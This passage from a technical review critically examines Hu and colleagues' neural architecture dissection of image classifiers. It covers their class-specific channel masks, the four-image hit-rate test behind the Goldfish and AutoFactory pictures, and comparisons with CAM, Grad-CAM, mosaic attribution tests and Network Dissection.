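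The published results show that these other influences are large. Hu and colleagues report that on ImageNet the masks of two classes overlap by only about 57% on average (channels in both masks divided by channels in either), whereas any two masks would be identical if ResNet50 kept every channel for every class. Two masks that each kept a random 73% of the channels would overlap by about the same amount. The overlap is slightly higher, at 59%, for pairs of classes that the network confuses, so the masks are not purely random.

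The supplement contains a second sign that training ended some way from the minimum. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, the reconstruction part of the loss, $\lVert r-\mu r\rVert^2$, stays between roughly 0.05 and 0.07 as $\beta$ rises from 0.010 to 0.055. At the minimum for an isolated channel, it would grow about 28-fold over that range. A mask may therefore depend partly on when training stopped.

### The first version of the objective

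In the first version of the paper, from 2020, Hu and colleagues used a simpler objective without information theory. They looked for the smallest set of channels that would leave the network's behaviour on the class as it was:

$$
L=\sum_{i=0}^{n}\lVert f_i-f_i'\rVert_2+\lambda\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\lVert \mu_i\rVert_1 .
$$

Here $f_i$ is the original activation of layer $i$, $f_i'$ is its activation with all earlier masks applied, and the last term of the first sum compares the final outputs. The second sum adds up the mask values, which roughly counts the remaining channels. $\lambda$ sets the penalty for keeping a channel. Hu and colleagues adjusted it by hand, using 6 for VGG16, 0.03 for ResNet50, 0.08 for DenseNet121 and 0.3 for DARTS-Net on ImageNet.

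If a layer had only one channel, the loss under this objective would be $\lVert f\rVert(1-\mu)+\lambda\mu$. This is smallest at $\mu=1$ when the channel's response is stronger than $\lambda$, and at $\mu=0$ when it is weaker. The first version therefore directly favours keeping channels that respond strongly to a class. In the 2021 version, the penalty grows with the square of the response, as the reconstruction error does, so that version does not directly favour these channels.

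In the first version, the sub-architecture has to reproduce the original output, including any mistakes, while in the second it has to give the correct label. A mask from the first version therefore comes closer to describing what the network already does. The second version can find channels that would give the right answer even for a photograph that the whole network misclassifies. The goldfish and car factory pictures come from the second version.

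### Near-perfect accuracy and what it leaves open

To check the masks, Hu and colleagues ran validation photographs of each class through the whole network and then through the sub-architecture for that class. On ImageNet, the whole networks classified between 70% and 90% of the photographs correctly for most classes, and the sub-architectures classified more than 90% correctly. On Places365, the whole networks classified between 40% and 70% correctly for most classes.

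| Network | ImageNet, whole network | ImageNet, sub-architecture | Places365, whole network | Places365, sub-architecture |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| VGG16 | 71.6% | 99.9% | 55.4% | 99.3% |
| ResNet50 | 76.1% | 99.9% | 55.6% | 99.9% |
| DenseNet121 | 74.4% | 96.5% | 55.5% | 98.8% |
| DARTS-Net | 73.3% | 99.9% | 54.5% | 99.9% |

This test does not establish Hu and colleagues' conclusion that each sub-architecture is tied to its class, because the goldfish mask was given only photographs of goldfish. A classifier that answered "goldfish" to every image would have scored 100%. The researchers acknowledge the problem when they write that the sub-architectures can output their class "regardless of which images are given".

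Suppose, for example, that a network has two channels at its last layer. The score for "goldfish" is three times the first channel's average minus the second's, and the score for "dog" is twice the second channel's average. On a photograph of a dog, the averages are 0.5 and 2, so "goldfish" gets −0.5 and "dog" gets 4. If a mask switches off the second channel, "goldfish" gets 1.5 and "dog" gets 0. The sub-architecture now classifies the dog as a goldfish, because the mask removed the channel that raised the "dog" score and lowered the "goldfish" score.

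In the 2020 version, Hu and colleagues also explain that they had to constrain every layer because a few units in the top layers are enough to produce the desired class. Without the constraint, the masks of the early layers could be all zeros, and the network would still give the right label while receiving nothing from the photograph.

The accuracy test therefore shows that NAD can find channels that push the output towards a class, but not whether those channels detect anything in the photograph. To test this, Hu and colleagues added the hit rate, which measures whether the highlighted pixels fall on the right image when four images share a frame.

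### Weighting channels by their effect on the score

Class activation mapping (CAM) keeps every channel and weights each one by its role in the class score. It works only for networks whose class scores are weighted sums of averaged feature maps. For such networks, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, apply the class weights at each position first and add up the positions last:

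$$
M_c(i,j)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{k}^{c}\,A_k(i,j),\qquad S_c=\sum_{i,j}M_c(i,j).
$$

As before, $A_k(i,j)$ is the value of channel $k$ at one position, and $w_k^c$ is the channel's weight for class $c$. The values in the map $M_c$ sum to the class score $S_c$, apart from a constant factor, so each cell's value is exactly its contribution to the score, which is not true of NAD's masks. On a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" was high on the round upper part and the map for "palace" was high on the flat lower part. The weights also rank the channels for each class. Detectors of dog faces and fur ranked high for "Lakeland terrier" in a network trained on ImageNet, and detectors of sofas, tables and fireplaces ranked high for "living room" in one trained on Places. ResNet50 and DenseNet121 already have the final layers that CAM requires, but VGG16 doesn't. When Zhou and colleagues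 replaced the last layers of a VGG network and retrained it, its error on ImageNet rose from 31.2% to 33.4%. CAM also covers only the last convolutional layer, so it could not produce a series of maps across layers.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need for a special ending. They measure how much the class score $y^c$ would change if a cell of feature map $A^k$ rose slightly, and average this gradient over the $Z$ cells of the map:

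$$
\alpha_k^c=\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad
L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^c A^k\Big).
$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so the map shows only positions that count in favour of the class. For networks that CAM can handle, Grad-CAM and CAM give the same weights up to a constant factor. Grad-CAM also works on an unmodified VGG16, so the network loses no accuracy. In an ImageNet test that required both the right class and a box in the right place, Grad-CAM's error was 56.5% for the first guess, against 57.2% for CAM with the altered VGG network. With five guesses, CAM was slightly better, at 45.1% against 46.4%. Grad-CAM in principle applies to any convolutional layer, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that in a ResNet the maps for different classes became much harder to tell apart towards the earlier layers. The early pictures in a layer-by-layer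 series would therefore lose their class-specific content. The weights describe the effect of small changes to a channel, so switching a channel off completely can have a different effect from the one they predict.

### Counting the channels that fire for a class

A much simpler rule is to count how often each channel is active for a class. Kuwajima, Tanaka and Okutomi (2019), in *Improving Transparency of Deep Neural Inference Process*, worked with the last convolutional layer of CaffeNet, an older network with 256 channels at that depth. For each class they took the 100 training photographs that the network classified most confidently. They recorded each channel's highest value on each photograph, scaled it by that channel's mean, and called the channel active if the result exceeded 2. They needed the scaling because channels differ greatly in their normal level. The most common value was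 0 for one channel and 38 for another. The five channels that were active most often then represented the class. For "ambulance", two of them responded to red and white or orange and white colouring, one to windows and two to tyres. The rule requires no training and is easy to check. When Kuwajima and colleagues deleted a sample class's frequent channels, accuracy for that class fell faster than when they deleted random ones. But a frequent channel need not be specific to the class. A tyre detector would probably also be active for "minivan" and "fire engine", and the rule does not compare classes.

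### Gates for single images

NAD's masks grew out of earlier work on single photographs. In *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, Wang et al. (2018) attach a control gate to every output channel of a trained network and learn the gate values for one input at a time. The channels that matter for that input form its routing path. These paths suit questions about individual predictions, and Wang et al. used them to detect images that had been tampered with. But a path for one goldfish photograph may reflect the pose of the fish or the colour of the water as much as the class. *Interpretable Disentanglement of Neural Networks by Extracting Class-Specific Subnetwork* (2019) applies the method to classes instead, learning one set of gates that minimises the average loss over a set of images. NAD does the same with a different loss.

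*Interpretable Neural Network Decoupling* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2019) builds the selection into the network. Before each convolution, a small module averages every incoming feature map, passes the averages through two layers of weights and outputs a 0 or 1 for each filter. The network then computes only the filters marked 1, which form the photograph's path, and this also saves time. Three additional losses shape the selection during training. The first requires a simple classifier to predict the photograph's class from the list of zeros and ones alone. The second brings the filters' average responses into line with the list, so that a filter should respond only to the kind of photograph for which it is selected. The third holds the number of active filters near a target, such as half. Paths for different classes therefore differ by design, whereas nothing in NAD's layer loss makes them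 differ. However, the training also changes the filters, so the paths describe the new network and may not exist in an ordinary VGG16 or ResNet50.

Researchers now also learn masks of this kind for language models. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* describes a binary mask over the features of sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's internal state as a combination of a few features. Learning this mask identified the relevant features more effectively than scoring each feature and applying a threshold. The mask is specific to a task, whereas NAD's is specific to a class, but both methods select a small set of components that preserves a behaviour.

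### Training filters for one class or one part

All of these rules must handle channels that serve many classes at once. Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, reduce this overlap during training. They add a table of gate values between 0 and 1, with a row for each class and a column for each filter in the last convolutional layer. In some training epochs (one in three for the small-image collection CIFAR-10), the network must classify each photograph using only the filters that the gates open for its class, and a penalty keeps most gates closed. In the other epochs, the network trains normally. After training, the network can run without the gates because its filters have become specialised.

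On CIFAR-10 this did not reduce accuracy (91.9% against 91.7% with normal training), but on ImageNet the accuracy of an 18-layer ResNet fell from 69.8% to 67.8%. With 1,000 classes and only 512 filters, classes have to share filters, and forcing the filters to separate seems to lower accuracy. However, the activation maps matched objects more closely. On photographs of cats, the highlighted region of a single filter overlapped the animal with an average IoU of 0.47, compared with 0.38 after normal training. Liang and colleagues also removed the filters assigned to "plane" from the CIFAR-10 network, which could then no longer recognise planes. A normally trained network could still recognise them after losing the tenth of its filters that responded most to planes.

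A filter used only for "cat" may still respond to the whole animal or to several parts of it. *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* (Quanshi Zhang, Ying Nian Wu and Song-Chun Zhu, 2018) adds a loss that compares each filter's feature map with a set of templates, each with a single peak at one position. The loss is low when the map has one compact peak on photographs of the filter's class and stays inactive on other photographs. This favours filters that respond to one part, such as a head, without needing part labels. However, the loss doesn't specify what the filter must respond to, so a filter that detects a compact patch of background that always appears with the class could also satisfy it.

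## The four-image test and the Goldfish and AutoFactory pictures

The accuracy of the "goldfish" sub-architecture is weak evidence about what its channels detect. Hu and colleagues therefore placed photographs of four classes in one frame, applied the mask for one class and measured where the remaining channels responded. If those channels detect something typical of goldfish, they should respond to the goldfish photograph more often than to the other three. The Goldfish and AutoFactory pictures come from this test.

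### The mosaics and the hit rate

Each mosaic is a two-by-two grid of validation photographs. The ImageNet example combines a goldfish, a damselfly (an insect similar to a dragonfly), a mobile phone and a chain-link fence. The Places365 example combines a car factory, a ball pit, a treehouse and a manufactured home. For each layer, Hu and colleagues show one activation picture made with all channels and one with only the channels in the class mask. Their main figure covers nine layers each for VGG16, ResNet50 and DARTS-Net, and all eight for DenseNet121. The Supplementary Material has every layer and eight more mosaics.

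The hit rate is the share of highlighted pixels that fall on the photograph of the chosen class:

$$
\text{hit rate}=\frac{\text{highlighted pixels on the chosen photograph}}{\text{all highlighted pixels}} .
$$

In a mosaic of 224 by 224 pixels, the top 5% is 2,509 pixels. If 1,800 of them lie on the goldfish photograph, the hit rate is 1,800/2,509, or 72%. A score of 100% is possible because each photograph fills 12,544 pixels, enough to contain the whole highlight. Hu and colleagues repeated the measurement 1,000 times with randomly selected classes and averaged the results for each layer.

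They left the whole network out of this experiment because its feature maps are the same for all four classes. Its average score is easy to work out, though, and it gives the chance level. Suppose that 70% of the whole network's highlight falls on the phone, 20% on the goldfish, 6% on the fence and 4% on the damselfly. The hit rate is then 70% if the phone is the target, 20% if the goldfish is, and so on, and the average over the four targets is 25%. In general, if $h_q$ is the share of the highlight on photograph $q$, then

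$$
\frac{1}{4}\sum_{q=1}^{4}h_q=\frac{1}{4},
$$

because the four shares add up to 1. This holds even if one photograph is much brighter or busier than the others, as long as each position in the frame is the target equally often.

With 1,000 mosaics, luck has little effect on the average. The standard error of a mean near 25% is at most 1.4 percentage points, so a layer that averages 30% is clearly above chance. A single picture, however, can score well by chance. In the example above, a map that does not depend on the class would still score 70% for "mobile phone".

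### Results layer by layer

Hu and colleagues published the hit rates as curves and described the curves' main features in the text. They also measured how much the masks of different classes overlap in each layer.

| Network | Layers shown | Hit rate | Overlap between class masks |
|---|---:|---|---|
| VGG16 | 13 | Rises from layer 8, highest in the last two layers | Above about 90% in the first seven layers |
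| ResNet50 | 17 | High in layers 12 to 14, highest in layer 16 | Falls from layer 4, lowest between layers 11 and 14 |
| DenseNet121 | 8 | Rises gradually but stays low | Low in all layers |
| DARTS-Net | 16 | ImageNet: high in layers 12 and 15; Places365: poor | Changes sharply, especially in layers 8, 12 and 15 |

In VGG16, the highlighting gradually concentrates on the goldfish or the car factory in the upper layers. Hu and colleagues interpret this as two stages, in which layers 8 to 10 group simple patterns into recognisable ones and layers 11 to 13 select those that belong to the class. They see a similar process in ResNet50 between layers 10 and 16, except that it skips layer 15 and ends one layer before the last. In DARTS-Net, the goldfish stands out in layers 12 and 15 of 16. In DenseNet121, layers 3 and 4 highlight little that seems useful for the class, although the last layer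 still highlights useful features. They conclude that a deeper layer does not always hold more meaningful information about the class.

### Overlap between class masks

The overlap in the table is the Jaccard similarity of two masks (IoU applied to lists of channels), averaged over all pairs of classes. Hu and colleagues take the high overlap in early layers to mean that classes share edge and colour detectors, and the lower overlap in later layers to mean that the classes separate.

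However, the overlap also depends on how many channels the masks keep. If two masks each keep a random fraction $p$ of a large layer, they share a fraction $p^2$ of its channels and together cover $2p-p^2$, so

$$
J=\frac{p^2}{2p-p^2}=\frac{p}{2-p}.
$$

For $p=0.95$ this is 90%, and for $p=0.5$ it is 33%. The overlap of over 90% in VGG16's early layers may therefore mean only that the masks drop very few channels there. In the 2020 version of the paper, Hu and colleagues reported that the share of channels kept generally falls with depth. If this also holds for the 2021 masks, the overlap would fall with depth even if the masks were random.

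In all four networks and on both collections, masks overlap slightly more between classes that the network confuses, which is better evidence that the masks reflect content. In VGG16 on ImageNet, the overlap averages 78.6% for confused classes and 73.7% for all others. The difference is never more than about 7 percentage points. For "bulbul", a songbird, the three most similar masks belonged to the coucal, the robin and the jay, all birds.

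### Skip connections and rival explanations

Hu and colleagues attribute the differences between networks to how the layers connect. In VGG16, where the layers form a single chain, information about the class builds up until the end. In ResNet50 and DARTS-Net, skip connections can carry what a middle layer extracts straight to the top, so selection can finish early. They argue that DenseNet121's dense connections spread the information over so many layers that no single layer shows it clearly.

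This account is plausible, but it does not fully explain the ResNet50 result. A skip connection can preserve a class-specific response from layer 16, which would make layer 17 about as good as layer 16. For layer 17 to be worse, something else has to add responses on the wrong photographs or change which channels are selected.

The coarse grid at the end of ResNet50 is one possible explanation. If the 17 layers are the first convolution and the 16 blocks, layers 15 to 17 divide the 224-pixel-wide mosaic into only 7 by 7 cells. Because seven is odd, the middle row and column lie across the borders between photographs, and 13 of the 49 cells cover more than one photograph. The highlight covers about two and a half cells. If one of them is in the middle column, half of it counts as a miss, and the hit rate drops by about 20 points. ResNet50's spots are also shifted right and down, which can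 move a response near the border onto the next photograph.

The grid could explain the weak result in layer 15, since layer 14 has 14 by 14 cells and none of them straddles a border. It can't explain why layer 16 does better than layer 17, because both have the same grid. The explanation also depends on the size of the mosaic, which Hu and colleagues do not state. If the mosaic were 448 by 448 pixels, the last grid would have 14 by 14 cells and none would straddle a border.

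Considering receptive fields leads to a different prediction. In ResNet50's last stage they are wider than a 224-pixel mosaic, so a cell on the goldfish can also respond to the phone. Each further block widens them by 64 pixels, which could make layer 17 worse than layer 16. By the same reasoning, however, layer 16 should be worse than layer 15, but it is better.

The masks themselves may be responsible. NAD learns separate mask values for every layer from a random start, and it may stop well before they settle. If the goldfish and phone masks are nearly the same in one layer, that layer will highlight nearly the same pixels for both classes and score close to 25%, even if it holds a lot of information about them. Relearning the masks from different random values might therefore move the peak at layer 16. In the 2020 version, Hu and colleagues averaged their results over several random starts,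 but they do not mention doing so for the hit rates.

DenseNet121 also fits this explanation. Its masks differ considerably from class to class, but they do little to move the highlight to the right photograph. Their average overlap on ImageNet is about 51%, the same as for two random masks that each keep 68% of the channels. The low hit rate may mean that dense connections mix up the information, as Hu and colleagues say, or that NAD did not find good masks for this network.

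Hu and colleagues attribute DARTS-Net's poor result on Places365 to the architecture search on CIFAR-10, whose classes are closer to ImageNet's than to scene categories. (The 2020 version mistakenly names ImageNet as the search data.) However, the search fixed only the connections and operations. The weights came from training on Places365, and the network classifies scenes almost as accurately as the other three. Hu and colleagues also used different values of $\beta$ for the two datasets, so the difference in results could come from the masks. Repeating the search on scenes would test their explanation.

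The four networks differ in depth, number of channels and $\beta$ as well as in skip connections. A fairer test of skip connections would apply NAD to a pair like He and colleagues' 34-layer networks, one with skip connections and one without, which would remove most of the other differences.

### Other mosaic tests

Other researchers use mosaics to evaluate attribution methods, which assign each position in an image a value for its contribution to a class score. Grad-CAM is one of these methods. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021), in *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications*, used a version now known as the grid pointing game. They arranged nine photographs of different classes in a three-by-three grid and computed

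$$
s_c=\frac{\sum_{p\in I_c}A^+(p)}{\sum_{p}A^+(p)},
$$

where $A^+(p)$ is the positive attribution for class $c$ at position $p$ and $I_c$ is the photograph of that class. Uniform attribution gives a score of 1/9, or 11%. Unlike the hit rate, this score counts strong responses more than weak ones and needs no 5% threshold.

Böhle and colleagues used only photographs that the network classified with high confidence, because a method can't be expected to pick out a photograph that the network doesn't recognise when it is shown alone. Hu and colleagues describe no such selection. Their whole networks misclassify about a quarter of the ImageNet photographs and almost half of the Places365 ones, which may lower the hit rates, especially for scenes.

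The Focus score uses mosaics in which two of the four photographs belong to the target class, so its chance level is 50%. Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues (2021) used it to test six attribution methods in *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases*. The table gives their results for Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer, from 10,000 mosaics for ImageNet and 6,700 for MIT67, a collection of indoor scenes. The MIT67 networks were first trained on Places365.

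| Network | Accuracy, ImageNet | Focus, ImageNet | Accuracy, MIT67 | Focus, MIT67 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AlexNet | 36.2% | 78.7% | 58.1% | 81.3% |
| VGG16 | 63.5% | 84.3% | 69.5% | 82.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 60.7% | 87.9% | 76.2% | 92.5% |

ResNet-18, which has skip connections, scores higher than VGG16 on both collections, even though it is slightly less accurate on ImageNet. Skip connections evidently do not prevent the last layer from separating the classes. The choice of method matters more than the choice of network. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient of the class score over noisy copies of the image, scored between 50% and 58% on the same mosaics, close to chance.

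These results concern a single layer. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) reports grid scores at every depth for seven networks, four of which have ResNet-style skip connections. Grad-CAM's scores were poor until close to the last layer, while the scores of two methods that use gradients at each position rose steadily towards that layer. The pattern was similar in all seven networks. This is evidence against a general rule that networks with skip connections finish selecting the class early. It does not refute the result for ResNet50, because ResNet50 was not among the seven and a small fall at the end would be compatible with the trend.

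The same study found a difference between VGG19 and ResNet152 that could easily be mistaken for an effect of skip connections. Blurring one kind of attribution map improved its score in VGG19 but not in ResNet152. The researchers suspected batch normalisation, which recentres and rescales each channel's values, because ResNet152 has it and the plain VGG19 doesn't. They repeated the test on a VGG19 with batch normalisation but no skip connections, and blurring didn't improve the score there either.

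All these tests assume that evidence for a class lies only in the photograph of that class. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, found a mosaic with two breeds of dog in which the score for one breed depended partly on the photograph of the other. An attribution method that highlighted both dogs would lose points on these tests, even though it described the network correctly. Rao and colleagues therefore built a stricter test, DiFull, in which each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classifier, so the other photographs cannot affect its score.

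In DiFull mosaics, two opposite corners show the same class, but only one can influence the score being tested. Grad-CAM highlighted both because it gives each channel a single weight for the whole image. A NAD mask also switches each channel on or off for the whole image, so it would very likely highlight both corners too. NAD pictures show where the selected channels respond, but some of those responses may not affect the class score.

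*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) extends the Focus score with metrics that also use negative attribution, meaning pixels that count against the target class. These metrics would not work for NAD because its masks only keep or drop a channel.

### Different rankings in 2020 and 2021

The two versions of Hu and colleagues' paper differ on which networks are easiest to interpret. The 2020 version has no hit rate and uses mosaics only as illustrations. Hu and colleagues instead ranked the networks by how much the overlap between masks varies across pairs of classes, after multiplying each overlap by the accuracies of the two sub-architectures. They reasoned that "hen" and "cock" should have similar masks and "hen" and "airplane" different ones, so a network that captures such relations should show a large variance.

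| Network | 2020 rank for interpretability | 2021 hit rate | 2021 extra overlap with confused classes, ImageNet | The same, Places365 |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| VGG16 | 1 | Highest in the last two layers | 4.85 points | 3.12 points |
| DARTS-Net | 2–3 | High in two layers on ImageNet, poor on Places365 | 7.05 points | 5.99 points |
| DenseNet121 | 2–3 | Low | 1.94 points | 1.93 points |
| ResNet50 | 4 | Highest one layer before the end | 2.29 points | 5.15 points |

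In 2020, Hu and colleagues concluded that adding a block's input to its output, as ResNet50 does, makes a network harder to interpret, and that concatenating feature maps, as DenseNet121 does, makes it easier. In 2021 they concluded that ResNet50 selects the class early and that DenseNet121's dense connections "severely" mix up the information. They judged VGG16 favourably both times but reversed the order of ResNet50 and DenseNet121.

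The variance used in 2020 has a weakness, because it would be just as large if "hen" resembled "airplane" and differed from "cock". Hu and colleagues partly addressed this by grouping 30 hand-picked classes by their masks. Related classes, such as different dogs or snakes, ended up together most often in VGG16 and least often in ResNet50. But the networks fall in the same order as in the 2020 ranking when sorted by the share of channels their masks keep, from VGG16 with the most to ResNet50 with the least. That share depends on the penalty $\lambda$, which Hu and colleagues set by hand for each network, so the ranking may reflect their settings as much as the networks.

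The objective for learning masks and the measure of success changed between the two versions, but the network designs did not. Neither conclusion about skip connections is secure until someone obtains the same ranking with different ways of learning the masks.

### The right photograph and the parts of the fish

A hit is any highlighted pixel on the photograph of the chosen class. In the worked example, the hit rate would still be 72% if all 1,800 hits were on the water around the goldfish. The other three photographs in that mosaic show an insect, a phone and a fence, so a detector of water or the colour orange could find the goldfish photograph as reliably as a detector of fins. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their own tests also cannot establish whether a highlight inside the correct photograph is in the right place.

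Hu and colleagues go further and say that the two classes "are gradually selected among the activated object parts". They base this on looking at the pictures. In the 2020 version they describe a mosaic containing a panda, in which VGG16's layers 1 to 4 highlight edges and colours, layers 5 to 9 highlight patterns such as the panda's eyes and a cock's head, and layers 10 to 13 keep only what belongs to the panda. These descriptions may well be accurate, but they did not count how often the highlights fell on eyes or heads. They calculated the hit rate from 1,000 random mosaics, whereas the 2021 paper and its supplement show ten, in which viewers have to judge the parts by eye.

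Misplaced attribution can reveal more about the parts a network uses than correctly placed attribution. Arias-Duart and colleagues searched for pairs of classes with low Focus scores and examined the best and worst mosaics for each pair. For "peacock" and "common iguana" in ResNet-18, one mosaic scored 82% and another 49%. In the second, much of the misplaced attribution fell on the round scale on the iguana's jowl, which resembles the eyespots on a peacock's feathers. This suggests that the network recognises peacocks partly by their eyespots, and covering the scale could test this. In a similar pair of mosaics for "classroom", the score fell from 85% to 60% when one of the classrooms had no tables in view.

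The supplement to Hu and colleagues' paper contains mosaics where this kind of confusion is likely. One includes two terriers, a Dandie Dinmont and a wire-haired fox terrier, and another includes a boxing ring and a gymnasium. If the mask for one terrier highlights the muzzles of both dogs, the hit rate falls, even though the channels may be responding to the part Hu and colleagues hope to find.

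Hu and colleagues provide two controls, the pictures from the whole network and the average over random mosaics. They report no results for random masks of the same size. Such masks have no connection to the target class, so they would also average 25% over many mosaics. A high average is therefore meaningful without this control, but judging individual pictures requires it. The Goldfish picture would be much less impressive if one random mask in five moved the highlight onto the goldfish than if one in a thousand did.

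It would also be useful to compare NAD's masks with masks of the same size that keep the channels most often active for the class, as in Kuwajima and colleagues' counting rule. If the counting masks scored as high, NAD's more complicated objective would add nothing to the pictures.

Another control is to replace the network's learned weights with random ones. Arias-Duart and colleagues did this with a VGG16 trained to distinguish dogs from cats, and the mean Focus score for Grad-CAM fell from 94% to 49%. Randomising only the top layer also reduced the score to chance. Applying this control to NAD would require learning new masks for the random network. Even random filters respond differently to different colours, so these masks might still find the goldfish by its orange colour. The hit rate could then be well above 25% even if the network had no detectors for fins, eyes or tails.

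## Testing whether highlighted regions are object parts

To check whether a highlighted region falls on a fin, a researcher needs an outline of the fin, either drawn by a person or computed by a segmentation model (a network that labels every pixel of an image). The researcher then measures how much the region and the outline overlap. Hu and colleagues did not make this comparison, so the evidence comes from studies of other networks, some very similar to theirs.

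### Scoring a fin detector

The usual measure is IoU. Suppose a fin fills 24 by 16 pixels, or 384, and a channel highlights a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, or 1,024. If 256 pixels belong to both, then

$$
\text{IoU}=\frac{256}{1{,}024+384-256}=\frac{256}{1{,}152}\approx 22\%.
$$

If the patch covered the whole fin, the score would rise to 384/1,024, or 37.5%, which is the maximum because the patch is larger than the fin. One bright cell in VGG16's last convolutional layer produces a patch of about this size. In ResNet50's last stage, the cells are twice as wide, so the patch would be 64 by 64 pixels and the maximum score would be 9.4%. A channel there could respond to every fin and nothing else, and still score below 10% because its map is coarse.

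Real channels show the same gap between IoU and average precision, which measures how well the strongest responses pick out true cases. In a study of networks trained on scenes, Zhou and colleagues found a channel whose highlights overlapped billiard tables with an IoU of only 3.2%, although its average precision was 42.6%. For a bed detector, the IoU was 24.6% and the average precision was 81.1%.

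In Network Dissection, Bau and colleagues calculate one IoU for a channel $k$ and a concept $c$ over a whole collection of images:

$$
\text{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}.
$$

Here $M_k(x)$ is the region that the channel highlights in image $x$, and $L_c(x)$ is the region labelled with the concept. They call a channel a detector if its score exceeds 0.04, and label it with its best-matching concept. The threshold is low to allow for coarse maps, but it also admits unreliable channels. Suppose 100 photographs each contain one 384-pixel fin, and a VGG16 channel highlights one 1,024-pixel patch in each. If the patch covers the fin in only 15 photographs and misses it in the other 85, the score is 4.3%, and the channel counts as a fin detector. With ResNet50's larger patches, the channel would need to cover the fin in 45 photographs.

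The method can also miss parts because they are rare. It highlights the top 0.5% of positions across the collection, so a concept that fills less than 0.02% of all pixels cannot reach 4%, even if every one of its pixels is highlighted. In photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, a 384-pixel fin would have to appear in at least one photograph in 38 to reach 4%. Bau and colleagues reduce this problem by leaving out images that have no labels of the relevant type, such as parts.

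### Object detectors in a network trained on scenes

Zhou and colleagues began with people's descriptions instead of outlines. They compared the two AlexNets in which they had measured receptive fields, one trained on ImageNet and the other on 2.4 million photographs of 205 types of place. For each channel, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, saw the 60 images with the strongest responses, cropped to the highlighted regions. The workers named the common theme, marked the images that did not fit it, and assigned the theme to one of six types, from simple colours to whole scenes. To catch careless workers, the researchers planted three wrong images in each set. They kept only the channels where more than 75% of the images fitted the theme, about 60% of each layer.

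In both networks, early layers responded mostly to colours and simple elements, and later ones to objects and scenes. The scene network had more object detectors, although it was trained without object labels. Of the 256 channels in its last pooling layer, 15 responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, with each channel responding to a particular kind. The ImageNet network had more detectors of object parts, most of them around the fourth layer. At the end of the network, 15 channels responded to dogs and several more to dogs' legs and bodies.

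In the scene network, the number of channels that detected an object correlated more strongly with how often that object was the most useful one for telling scenes apart (0.84) than with how often it appeared in a labelled collection of scenes (0.54). Zhou and colleagues also removed labelled objects from photographs one by one, for as long as the network still classified the scene correctly. The bed remained in 87% of the bedrooms and the bookcase in 96% of the bookstores. These results support treating objects as the parts of a scene, but 115 channels in the last pooling layer detected no object, and Zhou and colleagues could not rule out that the network also uses textures or parts of objects.

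### Counting parts, textures and colours by layer

Network Dissection replaced most of this human work with a collection of labelled images called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts. It combines five earlier collections and includes 234 kinds of object part. To check the automatic labels, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, also sorted the channels of an AlexNet trained on scenes by human description:

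| Layer | Channels | With a clear meaning | Colour | Texture or material | Part | Object | Scene |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 96 | 57 | 36 | 19 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 256 | 126 | 45 | 55 | 0 | 22 | 4 |
| 3 | 384 | 247 | 44 | 66 | 13 | 109 | 15 |
| 4 | 384 | 258 | 19 | 81 | 17 | 127 | 14 |
| 5 | 256 | 194 | 12 | 31 | 16 | 114 | 21 |

This fits the progression that Hu and colleagues describe in VGG16, from edges and colours to recognisable patterns. But part detectors are a small group at every depth. In the last layer, object detectors outnumber them seven to one, so a highlight on a wheel could easily come from a channel that responds to whole cars.

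In the last layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, against 91% of those written by people. Some disagreements affect whether a channel counts as a part detector. People called one channel a window detector, but its best automatic match was "chequered". They described another as "horizontal lines", while the automatic label was "crosswalk". The automatic method also finds fewer detectors. For an AlexNet trained on scenes, MIT CSAIL lists 99 of 256 channels above the threshold, covering 61 concepts. Six of these channels share the label "tree", with scores between 0.04 and 0.06.

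A further experiment tested whether single channels are the right thing to examine. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 channels of the last layer with random mixtures that preserved all the information, and the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the later layers on the mixed channels, accuracy was 51.7%, compared with 51.9% for the original channels. Trained channels therefore match human concepts far better than expected by chance, which is a good reason to visualise them. But a network can classify about as well when hardly any single channel matches a part, so a lack of fin detectors would not prove that a network ignores fins.

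Zhou and colleagues rank designs by the number of distinct concepts in the last convolutional layer, with ResNet first, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. This is hard to reconcile with either of the rankings by Hu and colleagues, who placed ResNet50 last in 2020 and found low hit rates for DenseNet121 in 2021. Layer size explains part of the difference, because a layer with 2,048 channels has more chances to match a concept than one with 512. VGG comes first when the number of concepts is divided by the number of channels. Zhou and colleagues also tested deeper versions, with 152 layers for ResNet and 161 for DenseNet. Even so, DenseNet's high rank suggests that its channels hold recognisable content, and that NAD's masks may have failed to show it.

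### VGG16 trained on Places365

The closest match to the AutoFactory case is the 2020 study by Bau and colleagues of a VGG16 trained on Places365. They used a segmentation model to outline 1,825 concepts, highlighted the top 1% of each channel's responses instead of the top 0.5%, and kept the threshold of 4%. The 512 channels of the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 kinds of part, 12 materials and 8 colours. Channels two layers earlier matched the most kinds of part, 25, along with 28 kinds of object.

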